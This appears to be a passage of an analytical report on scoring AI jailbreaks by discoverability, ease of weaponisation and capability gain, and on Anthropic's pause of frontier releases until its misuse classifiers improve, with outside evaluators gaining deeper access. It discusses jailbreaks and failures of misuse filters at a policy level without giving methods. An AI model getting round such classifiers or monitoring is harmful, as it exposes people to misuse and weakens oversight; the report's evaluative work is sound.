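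Two of the axes, discoverability and ease of weaponisation, measure factors that red-team hours and arithmetic operation counts leave out. The discoverability score rises once someone publishes a jailbreak, and ease of weaponisation reflects the skill and labour an attacker needs.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools gives the same dangerous output a lower score as the models on the market become more capable, even if the harm it can do stays the same. Each developer could then call a jailbreak of its own model minor because a competitor's model offers the same help. The comparison still makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, because blocking it achieves little if attackers can easily switch to another model. It is less suitable for deciding how much risk the whole industry should accept.

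### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

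Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, a separate delay announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this delay does not affect the models already on sale. The release pause has no fixed end date and depends on the classifiers.

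The admission is consistent with the June claim that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, because a more capable model can do more damage when a filter fails and so needs a better filter. It is also more credible than most company statements about safety, since the pause delays products that Anthropic could sell. But Amodei's explanation omits the standard and the test results that fell short of it, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the gap.

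Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. With enough access, such evaluators could publish figures missing from the Fable 5 announcements, such as the number of attempts used to calculate a blocking rate or the share of harmless requests blocked. They could not count successful attacks that no one had noticed.
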